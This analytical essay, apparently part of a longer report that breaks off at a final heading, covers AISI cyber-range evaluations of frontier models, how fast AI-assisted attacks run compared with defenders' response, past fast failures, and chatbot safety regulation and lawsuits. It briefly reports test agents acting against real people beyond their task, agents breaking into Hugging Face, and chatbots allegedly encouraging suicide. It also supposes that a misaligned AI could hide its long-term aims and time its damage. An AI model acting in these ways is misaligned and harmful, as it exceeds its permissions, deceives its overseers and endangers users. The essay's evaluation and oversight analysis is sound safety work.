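The most useful measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It gives them self-contained hacking tasks and records or estimates how long each would take a human expert. From this it works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes of expert time.

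AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November had been eight months. The length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the slower pace and nearly sixfold at the faster one. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals and put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months.

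Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat both of AISI's trends. It isn't clear by how much, because Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time. Those are the only tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and few experts have been timed on them. Still, the estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one earlier model is left out.

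A real attack chains many such tasks together, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A later version of the model finished it in six of ten attempts, and finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in three of ten.

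On December 1 the institute published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which took five months to build and simulates a company doing secret commercial research. Earlier ranges had a weak path built in, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that this one had no deliberately planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research computers in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

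Fast feedback also helped within each attack. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that pace, one copy could make about 570 such attacks a year for roughly $96,000. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

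### How closely the range resembles a defended network

Zero Energy had better security than the earlier ranges, but it still differed from a real company in ways that matter.

| In Zero Energy | In a real company |
|---|---|
| Automatic protection on the computers, but nobody responding to alerts | Security staff may notice the attack and cut it off |
| Access to internal systems from the start, because of a setup error, though no login details | An outside attacker has to get in first |
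| Some Windows protections off, because they worked badly in the simulation | Those protections may be on |
| A small network, all on the company's premises | Most companies rely on cloud services for logins and security |
| No real users and no neglected old systems | Attackers can trick employees and exploit old machines |
| The models' own safeguards off | Users of public models have to get around safeguards and monitoring |

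Most of these differences made the test easier than attacking a well-run company, though having no users or old machines made it harder. Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the NCSC, said the results don't show that AI can evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He told British organisations that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some of the country's company networks on their own.

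In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for the models' skill, which a bigger budget or a human helper might improve. But the findings don't establish a minimum success rate against a company with a working security team, because the models never faced one.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same AI attacker with and without AI defenders in the network. In a military scenario, the attacker took all 16 computers when they were undefended and none when an AI defended them. In a company scenario, the defender slowed the attack threefold and cut the number of captured computers by 45%. A smaller defending model spotted the attacker in the company scenario ten times faster, but it saved no computers because it made serious mistakes,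 including locking itself out. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell security AI or cyber ranges, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

Real products are also harder than practice tasks. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category.

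### Laboratory skill by comparison

Biology is a good test of the idea that AI learns fastest where a computer can mark the answer, because written questions are easy to mark and laboratory work isn't. On AISI's biology questions, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%, and leading models now score far higher. AISI adds that the knowledge these questions test is far from enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give.

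The novice laboratory trial of summer 2025 fits this pattern. Hong and colleagues found that AI made no clear difference to whether people finished the work, although people with AI succeeded at one task, growing cells, about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. In molecular cloning (copying and joining pieces of DNA), the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, and people with AI requested the right materials about as often as people without it. A programmer who gets a wrong line of code usually sees an error at once, but a novice who orders the wrong reagent may lose days before finding out. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

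Novice hackers seem better placed. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that an AI coding agent can now both write and run scripts, although some beginners may still find it daunting to install.

The comparison is unfair to biology in one way, because the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, while the Zero Energy results come from the end of 2026. A model released a month after the trial ended could reliably do only hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes or less. A single trial also can't show how fast laboratory help is improving. The evidence supports the claim that hacking skill is growing very quickly, but only weakly supports the claim that it is growing faster than laboratory skill.

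### What small failures teach defenders

Fast feedback helps defenders too. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used leading models to search a test version of their own research platform for setup mistakes, then fixed several real ones. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI gave approved defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work.

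The institute also learned from a small failure of its own. That summer, agents it was testing used their internet access to act against real people, which was outside their task. Within weeks, the institute had paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume.

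If a whole field learned like this, it might never have a large disaster. Suppose one incident in 1,000 would be a disaster. If nobody learns anything, the chance of at least one disaster in the first 1,000 incidents is 63%, and it keeps rising after that. If repairs after each incident make the next one 1% less likely to be a disaster, the chance that a disaster ever happens is only about 10%. If the repairs make it only 0.1% less likely, that chance is 63%. So a long run of small failures is reassuring only if people fix the weaknesses that could also cause a large one.

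Cyberattacks often begin in familiar ways. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* summarises the National Cyber Security Centre's report for the year to August 2026. The centre received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, of which 337 needed its help and 80 were nationally significant. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account. Sam Thornton, who has worked in security for more than 20 years, told ITPro he was frustrated that default passwords were still being discussed.

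Part of the reason may be that attackers get better feedback than defenders. An attacker learns at once that a trick works and can use it on thousands of other organisations the same day. The victim may not notice for months, and may then tell nobody. AI agents can also build on each other's work. In RAND's tests, one model continued a break-in that a different model had started, which saved time and money.

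### Where the first visible event may be large

In slow domains, defenders get little of this practice. A failed experiment in a private laboratory usually harms nobody, so the authorities may never hear of it. A group could fail for years, as Aum Shinrikyo did with biological weapons, and its first success might be an outbreak. If half of the visible events in a domain are disasters, then half the time the first one is a disaster, and even perfect learning from it comes too late.

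Slow feedback should also delay some kinds of misaligned action. A developer can score a hacking attempt in minutes, but can't find out whether a two-year plan works until two years have passed. Skill at long schemes should therefore arrive later than skill at hacking, unless models can apply what they learn on short tasks to long ones. Agents have already broken rules in crude ways that don't require long-term planning.

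### Many small cyber harms, and an uncertain large one

Based on the speed of feedback, we can predict fairly confidently that there will be many small cyber harms soon. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years. Haigh also expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking skill during 2027, since open-weight models have been four to six months behind the leading ones. AISI found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, so criminals who avoid the big companies' safeguards now have less time to wait.

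The date of the first large cyber disaster is much harder to predict. Suppose one nationally significant attack in 5,000 kills fifty people. At 80 such attacks a year, Britain would wait about 60 years on average for one that deadly. If AI makes these attacks ten times as common, the wait falls to about six years. If defenders also learn enough from the extra attacks to make each one a fifth as likely to kill fifty people, the wait rises to about 31 years.

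Better tests could narrow the gap between the six-year and 31-year figures. The institute plans to add active defences to its cyber ranges, and Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version of Zero Energy will test models starting from outside the network as well as inside. If the models still succeed every time, the six-year figure will look more realistic.

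## How fast damage spreads compared with how fast people can stop it

An attack or an error keeps doing damage until somebody stops it, so a small fault that people catch late can do more harm than a large one they catch at once. If r(t) is the damage per minute at time t, and people stop it after T minutes, the total damage is

D = ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt

Total damage is the damage per minute added up over the response time. At a steady $1 million a minute, a one-hour response allows $60 million of damage, and a two-hour response allows $120 million.

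The response time consists of detection (noticing that something is wrong), diagnosis (working out what it is), decision and action. Suppose a hospital's computers start failing at 3 a.m. Staff notice within five minutes, spend an hour working out that it is an attack, wait half an hour for someone with the authority to disconnect the network, and need ten minutes to do it. Instant detection would save only five of those 105 minutes.

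Delay does far more harm when the damage spreads. If the damage doubles every d minutes and people need t minutes to stop it, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d). With a ten-minute doubling time, it grows 64-fold in one hour and 4,096-fold in two, so the second hour adds 64 times as much damage as the first.

Damage never spreads this fast for long. At that pace, one infected computer would become 69 billion after six hours, more than exist on Earth. Real outbreaks slow down because they run out of targets, hit the same victims again, clog the networks they travel through, or frighten people into disconnecting. Market crashes slow down because falling prices eventually attract buyers.

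### Four fast failures

Modern AI caused none of the following cases, but they show what people can and can't do when a computer system fails quickly.

| Case | Speed | Response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer worm, 2003 | Infections doubled every 8.5 seconds at first | Many sites blocked it within an hour | At least 75,000 computers infected, flights cancelled, cash machines down (no reliable dollar figure) |
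| Flash crash, 2010 | US share prices fell 5 to 6% in minutes | Automatic five-second halt | Prices mostly recovered within half an hour (no agreed total for traders' losses) |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | More than 4 million unintended trades | 45 minutes | More than $460 million |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | About 8.5 million computers crashed | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, days to repair the computers | About $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, on one estimate |

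The Slammer worm attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which the company had released a fix six months earlier. Each copy fitted into a single 404-byte packet and sent itself to random internet addresses without waiting for a reply. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At its initial pace, it would have gone from one machine to 75,000 in under two and a half minutes, but it soon slowed because its own traffic overloaded the networks.

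People blocked Slammer within an hour, which was fast for a human response and relieved the congestion. But it didn't limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Code Red, a worm from 2001, spread more slowly, with infections doubling every 37 minutes, but it infected more machines than Slammer, over 359,000, because more were vulnerable to it.

The flash crash began when an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the US stock market. The program based its pace on trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster as panic increased trading. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds, and Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official report's finding that prices stabilised when trading resumed. The program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day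 caused flash crash, say regulators*. The halt therefore ended the fall before anyone had found its cause, and faster than a person could have decided to act.

Staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had time to act but made things worse, mainly because they misdiagnosed the problem. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found that they had put new trading software on seven of eight servers. On the eighth, old code started running again and sent orders without stopping. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but staff didn't treat them as alarms. When the losses began, staff suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which set the old code running there too. Knight lost about $10 million a minute.

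CrowdStrike sells security software that updates itself on customers' computers. In July 2024 a faulty update crashed Windows machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the harm came afterwards, because many of the crashed machines could not receive the correction and technicians had to repair them by hand, often one at a time.

All four cases fell far short of the threshold for a serious disaster. Even at the rate Knight lost money, losing $100 billion would take almost a week, and Knight would have run out of money on the first day. Some harm, such as a death in a hospital, can't be reversed, but much of the harm in these cases could be. For example, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the most absurd trades from the flash crash.

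### How fast AI-assisted attackers work

Greig reports that Canada's cyber security centre has dealt with attacks in which the attackers gained administrator access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target. An administrator can create accounts, read private data and switch services off. The FBI and Microsoft give the same figure. Microsoft's refers to the Chinese-aligned group that attacked ConnectWise's customers in October 2026. All three may have been looking at some of the same attacks, so their figures don't necessarily confirm each other independently.

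Other AI-assisted attacks took longer. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a campaign against schools and universities that the security company Kaspersky investigated. The attackers broke in by hand, spent a day looking around and did nothing for two weeks. After they installed an AI agent, gaining control of the administrators' accounts took three to four days. Much of that time was waiting, since one stage that included copying passwords from several machines and exporting a database took less than an hour. Ankura (2026) describes an attacker who used AI to help take over much of a company's cloud system in about 72 hours.

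Criminals were already fast before the current tools appeared. Microsoft's *Storm-1175 focuses gaze on vulnerable web-facing assets in high-tempo Medusa ransomware operations* (2026) describes a gang that often goes from break-in to ransomware within a few days, and sometimes within 24 hours. CrowdStrike found that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the network, and 27 seconds in the fastest case, according to Express Computer's *2026 CrowdStrike Global Threat Report* (2026). So a year before the autumn 2026 attacks, a security team that needed an hour to respond was often too late to stop an intruder from spreading.

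AI agents seem to make a larger difference to how much one attacker can do at once. An executive at CrowdStrike said that a person can type up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX, the open-source attack tool, could exceed 1,500. The espionage group using ARTEX attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days with a single controller. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike believes the group got into about 140 of them, though it has only moderate confidence about many beyond the nine confirmed cases. If that figure is right, the success rate was about 70%, rather than the 4% implied by the confirmed cases alone, and well over a hundred security teams had to respond to one group in less than two weeks.

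Unit 42 describes an intrusion that took less than ten hours and would normally have taken a team of people about two weeks. Part of the evidence that AI made the difference is weak, because it comes from the attacker's own boast during ransom negotiations. Attackers also lose time when people have to make decisions. In the ARTEX campaign, for example, an operator stepped in at important points to tell the agents what to do next.

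Defenders' response times are harder to find, because victims rarely know or publish when an attack began. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on October 15, discovered two days later that someone had gained access to the identities its backup software uses, and then took several services offline. In two days, an attacker who needs three hours per target could attack 16 one after another, and many more by working on several at once.

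Canada's foreign ministry learned on November 25 of a breach in the website it uses for export permits and restored the site on November 28, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says* reports that the breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents. The government believes the attackers used AI but hasn't confirmed it. It also hasn't said when they got in, so the three days don't include any time they spent in the system before the ministry found out.

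Some delays are mainly organizational. Canada's auditor general found that poor information sharing slowed the government's response to a January 2024 attack and gave the attacker longer access to personal data (Global News, *‘Significant gaps’ in government’s cybersecurity services*, 2025). Developers can also be slow. OpenAI took eight days to find that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

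An intruder who gains privileged access in three hours still needs more time to cause a disaster, since damaging machinery usually takes much longer than stealing data. The three-hour figure mainly shows that if people have to notice an intruder and meet to discuss it before acting, they will often be too late to keep the intruder from getting into a position to do harm.

### Slow damage can outrun people too

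In the doubling formula, speed matters only through the ratio t/d, the number of times the damage doubles before people stop it. A computer worm that doubles every ten minutes grows eightfold if an automatic system stops it in half an hour. An epidemic that doubles every five days, 720 times more slowly than the worm, grows about a thousandfold if the authorities take fifty days to stop it.

People could easily be that late, because early cases may look like flu, infected people can travel before they feel ill, and a laboratory may not test for a disease it has never seen. Suppose ten people catch an engineered disease that kills 1% of those it infects, and the total number of cases doubles every five days. After fifty days, about 10,000 people have caught it and about 100 will die, even if nobody else catches it after that. If the authorities stop the spread ten days sooner, about 26 die,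 which keeps the outbreak below the fifty-death threshold. Stopping it ten minutes sooner would make no visible difference.

Harm to chatbot users may accumulate steadily rather than double. If a change to a popular chatbot led to one extra suicide a week among its users worldwide, it would take almost a year to cause fifty deaths. The company could undo the change in minutes, but it might take years to find out that it should, because each family and each doctor would see only one death, and people also kill themselves for many other reasons.

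Trading and software failures are dangerous because people have so little time to act, while the danger with epidemics and chatbots is that people may not know they need to act. Better emergency procedures would therefore help little with a chatbot that nobody suspects of causing harm, just as better health statistics would have done nothing for Knight Capital.

A group that wants to destroy equipment can spread quietly through many networks for months, doing little noticeable damage, and then strike them all within a minute. Accidents aren't timed this way, though a shared fault that appears only in rare conditions can have a similar effect. A misaligned AI system could also delay the damage deliberately if it had long-term aims and could hide them. Because attackers can choose their timing, a deliberate attack is more likely than an accident of the same speed to overwhelm the people responding.

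### Stopping the spread before people understand it

The five-second halt in 2010 worked because nobody had to diagnose the problem first. That June the SEC approved a similar rule for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that if a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, all US markets had to stop trading it for the next five. A false alarm does little harm because most investors can wait five minutes, but halting a hospital or a power grid does far more.

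Software companies can limit damage by releasing an update in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to 1% of the affected computers first and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company later promised to release updates in stages. Staged releases work best when a fault appears immediately, as that one did.

But security updates can't wait long. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that in 88% of attacks on publicly disclosed flaws in the first half of 2026, the break-in came within 48 hours of the disclosure. The owners of the machines that Slammer infected had had six months to install the fix. If a company releases a fix in four stages a day apart, its last customers get it after three days. The pressure to move faster leads to the kind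 of hurried fixes that may have caused the November outages.

Separating networks limits damage even if the response gets no faster. If a company splits 1,000 computers into ten equal sections with no connection between them, a worm that gets into one section can infect only 100. In practice, companies need connections, and attackers look for them. ConnectWise's customers had given its software standing access to their systems, so one break-in led to attempts on many other organisations. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence* recommends that organisations trust no person or program by default and check every request for access afresh, including requests from AI agents.

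Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could stop a worm as fast as Slammer. Simple ones already stop a lot. In the ConnectWise campaign, the attackers' agents made more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords, and automatic lockouts caught almost 98% of them. None of the guesses worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. But lockouts only respond to wrong passwords, so they didn't stop the agents from using stolen credentials that belonged to ConnectWise's own programs to sign in more than 200 times in under four minutes.

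Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that physical limits protect people less from software agents than from armed drones. A runaway drone eventually needs fuel and ammunition, but a software agent can copy itself and keep attacking without either. They recommend AI defences and non-computerised backups for essential services. With such a backup, a water company could keep pumping even if removing the attacker took weeks.

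Today's agents depend on computers other than the ones they attack. In one of the October intrusions, ARTEX's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) using AI models that ran elsewhere. A worm like Slammer needs only the machine it has just infected, but these agents stop if the company that runs the model closes the attacker's account. Closing the account won't work if attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers or on stolen ones, although such a model is still much harder to copy from victim to victim than Slammer's 404-byte packet.

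### When automatic responses interact

An automatic response can itself do harm. The CrowdStrike outage came from an automatic defence, an update meant to help the software recognise new attacks. Sites could safely block Slammer because it used a channel that carried little other traffic. Moore and colleagues think that if it had travelled as ordinary web traffic, blocking it could have done more damage than the worm. Even careful precautions can cause disruption. CityNews' *Carney says threat of AI-powered cyberattacks will only increase* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that governments now have to fix flaws much faster than before, and that this often means suspending services.

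The danger is greater when several automatic systems react to one another. During the flash crash, many trading firms' programs paused automatically when prices moved abnormally, to limit the firms' losses. Each pause was sensible, but together they removed most of the buyers. Sell orders remained in the market, and some shares in large companies sold for a penny. A timeline from the SEC (2010) also lists slowdowns in trading and "declarations of self help", in which one exchange stops sending orders to another that seems to be malfunctioning. These are the kind of separate precaution that could make a crash worse, though the timeline doesn't show that they caused this one.

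The five-second halt had the opposite effect because it stopped buyers and sellers of that contract at the same time. The June 2010 rule applied to every US market for the same reason.

AI defences could repeat the mistake in places where a pause is dangerous. Suppose a medical supplier's AI system detects an intruder and cuts the company's connections. A hospital's system treats the loss of contact as a sign of attack and disconnects the pharmacy. Nearby hospitals' systems then block messages from the first hospital, including patients' records, just as it starts sending them its emergency patients. This is the tight coupling that worried Perrow. Patients could die even if the first alarm was false.

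Each organisation can test its own automatic shutdown, but the dangerous behaviour appears only when many shutdowns interact. Joint exercises could reveal some of it, if hospitals and their suppliers were willing to switch systems off on purpose. One regulator could approve the same trading halt for all the stock exchanges, but no one has that authority over every hospital, supplier and software company whose systems might react to one another.

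## Existing safeguards and scale of use: certified industries and consumer chatbots

Some industries have an authority that can order everyone to stop using a product. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash. Consumer chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, but in most countries no regulator can order a similar halt to their use.

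That contrast suggests a hypothesis about the order: AI will do serious harm first where the most people use it and the safeguards are newest, even if the worst possible accident is much larger somewhere else. As a formula,

expected harm per year = E × h × f

The exposure, E, is the number of uses a year, h is the average harm per use if there were no safeguards, and f is the share of that harm that the safeguards fail to stop.

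Suppose people have 500 billion chatbot conversations a year, and one in a billion would lead to a death without safeguards. Safeguards prevent 80% of those deaths, which leaves 100 a year. Now suppose an AI system helps to control 40 million flights a year. Without safeguards, one flight in 10,000 would crash and kill 150 people, so a flight would be 15 million times as dangerous as a conversation. But safeguards prevent all but one in a million of these crashes, which leaves an average of 0.6 deaths a year.

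The chatbot does far more harm, but its victims die separately. The flight software causes one crash every 250 years on average, and every crash kills more than fifty people. The formula therefore predicts where harm appears first, which may not be where the first disaster happens. The chatbot causes more than fifty deaths in six months if scattered deaths are counted together, but it may never cause that many in a single event.

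The flight software is safe only because f is so small. If a new component weakened the safeguards enough to raise f a hundredfold, f would still be only one in 10,000, but there would be a crash every two and a half years.

### How a mature regime works

For airliner software, engineers first work out the worst thing a fault could do. If a fault could bring the aircraft down, the software falls under the strictest of the five levels in the DO-178C standard, and the developer has to meet 71 objectives. Developers must trace every requirement to specific code and to a test of that code. They must also show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome on its own.

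Regulators want failures that could destroy an aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate this by flying. Regulators instead rely heavily on evidence about how the developer built the software. Developers can't easily provide such evidence for a large language model, because they can't match each requirement to particular lines of code. This is one reason people adopt AI slowly in the most dangerous jobs.

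Checks continue after an aircraft enters service. Airlines and manufacturers must report serious faults. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and can ground a whole fleet. An independent board investigates crashes, and it can criticise the FAA because it doesn't write the rules.

Medical devices go through a similar but looser process. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires clinical evidence for the riskiest devices. For a moderate-risk device, the maker usually only has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and most AI devices have reached the market this way. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days, and the FDA can order a recall. But no independent board routinely investigates deaths involving medical devices.

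### Driver assistance and robotaxis

Cars fall between certified industries and consumer chatbots. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and they could sell driver-assistance software to millions of people without first proving to a regulator that it was safe. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report serious crashes in which such a system was running.

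In April 2024 NHTSA closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. Tesla had already recalled two million cars and changed their software, and the agency opened a second inquiry into whether the change worked. The safeguards operated, but only after several years of crashes that killed one or two people at a time.

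Robotaxis started under tighter control. California requires permits, and it suspended Cruise's in 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged an injured pedestrian. Researchers at Waymo compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. That is impressive, even allowing for the company's interest in the result. But the distance is too short to show much about deaths. Americans' driving causes about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused less than one death over that distance.

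The two records aren't directly comparable. NHTSA's crash reports don't include the miles people drove with driver assistance on, and a carmaker whose cars send back data automatically will find and report more crashes than one whose cars don't. Still, more deaths have involved the system that companies sold widely under light rules than the one that needed permission to operate, which fits the hypothesis.

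### A million people in distress

Exposure is far larger for chatbots. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people. An estimated 0.07%, or about 560,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and some people are in both groups. OpenAI cautions that because these conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them could change the figures a lot, and that its detection system produces false alarms.

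These people's distress doesn't mean that ChatGPT harmed them. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered the rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year. That is more than ten times the fifty-death threshold, but the change would not be visible in national statistics.

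Some evidence suggests that chatbots can help. In a 2025 trial by researchers at Dartmouth College, people with depression used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks, and their symptoms fell by about half, a much larger improvement than among people on a waiting list. But its makers designed Therabot for treatment, and staff monitored the conversations. In an earlier survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 30 said without prompting that it had stopped them from considering suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so we can't tell what would have happened to those students without the app. Nobody has a good estimate of the net effect of general chatbots on suicide.

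Measurements of the safeguards are better, though most come from OpenAI. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its October 2025 model gave undesirable answers 9% of the time, compared with 23% for the previous version. OpenAI estimated that such answers had become 65% rarer in ordinary use. If the number of users had doubled over the same period, the total number of undesirable answers would still have fallen by 30%. The clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good answer is also uncertain.

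OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards have broken down in long conversations, and that its filters sometimes let harmful content through because they rate it as less serious than it is. A year later, the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested the teenage version of OpenAI's chatbot with more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. A quarter of the answers offered no hotline or other help, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), which takes the figure from Oregon's complaint against the company. The two tests used different questions, so they don't show whether the safeguards got worse, but both failure rates are far too high for aviation, where f has to be tiny.

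### The lawsuits

Twelve cases against OpenAI were enough for a California court to coordinate them in February 2026, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. By December there were 33, on the count of Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a small local site. Not all of them involve a death. These are the main fatal cases, in the coordinated proceeding and elsewhere:

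| Case | Deaths | What the plaintiffs allege | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine and four others, aged 16 to 48 | 5 | ChatGPT encouraged suicide or deepened delusions | Coordinated in San Francisco |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | 1 | Dark philosophical conversations led to his suicide | Filed in October |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother | 2 | ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, and he killed her and himself | One suit coordinated, another continuing in federal court |
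| Bowen Wan, 31 | 1 | ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from epilepsy medicine | Filed in October |
| Florida State University shooting, 2025 | 2 | ChatGPT enabled the attack | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims |
| Tumbler Ridge school shooting, Canada, 2026 | 6 at the school | ChatGPT helped and encouraged the attacker | OpenAI disputes that it had a duty to warn the police |

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the first five deaths, and The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* covers the Soelberg suits. Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026) describes the Florida motion. Field's *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (2026) explains the company's argument that courts shouldn't hold it to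 the standard for psychotherapists, who have to report a patient's credible threats. None of these accounts reports a verdict on whether ChatGPT caused a death.

The Wan case has the clearest chain of events. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* describes her parents' complaint. ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision, then wrote a plan to cut her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days. When she reported confusion and missing time, it allegedly attributed them to her brain adjusting. She died in February 2026 of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, with very little of the drug in her body. These findings don't prove the chatbot caused her death, because people with epilepsy sometimes die this way while taking their medicine.

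States have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that attorneys general filed on October 14. Florida had sued in June, and Oregon followed in November. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they weren't. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Fortune adds that all the incidents in the suits may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced its version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

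### What the new rules require

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a child, they must also remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is a machine. From July 2027, companies must report how often they refer users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue.

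China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human companionship. The draft required companies to have a person take over the conversation when a user mentioned suicide, and to contact a guardian or someone else the user had named. The final rules took effect in July 2026.

California's law is a start, but it lacks most of what protects airline passengers.

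| | Airliner software | Driver assistance | Chatbots in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The regulator approves it | The carmaker certifies its own cars | The company runs its own tests |
| Reports | Serious faults and accidents | Serious crashes | Referrals to crisis services, from 2027 |
| Investigation | Independent board | Mainly the regulator | Mainly the courts |
| Withdrawal | The regulator can ground aircraft | The regulator can order a recall | Usually the company decides |

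The reporting rule is especially limited because a count of referrals shows only how often the safeguard switched on. To estimate f, a regulator would also need to know how often it should have switched on but didn't.

### Whether chatbots have already caused the first serious harm

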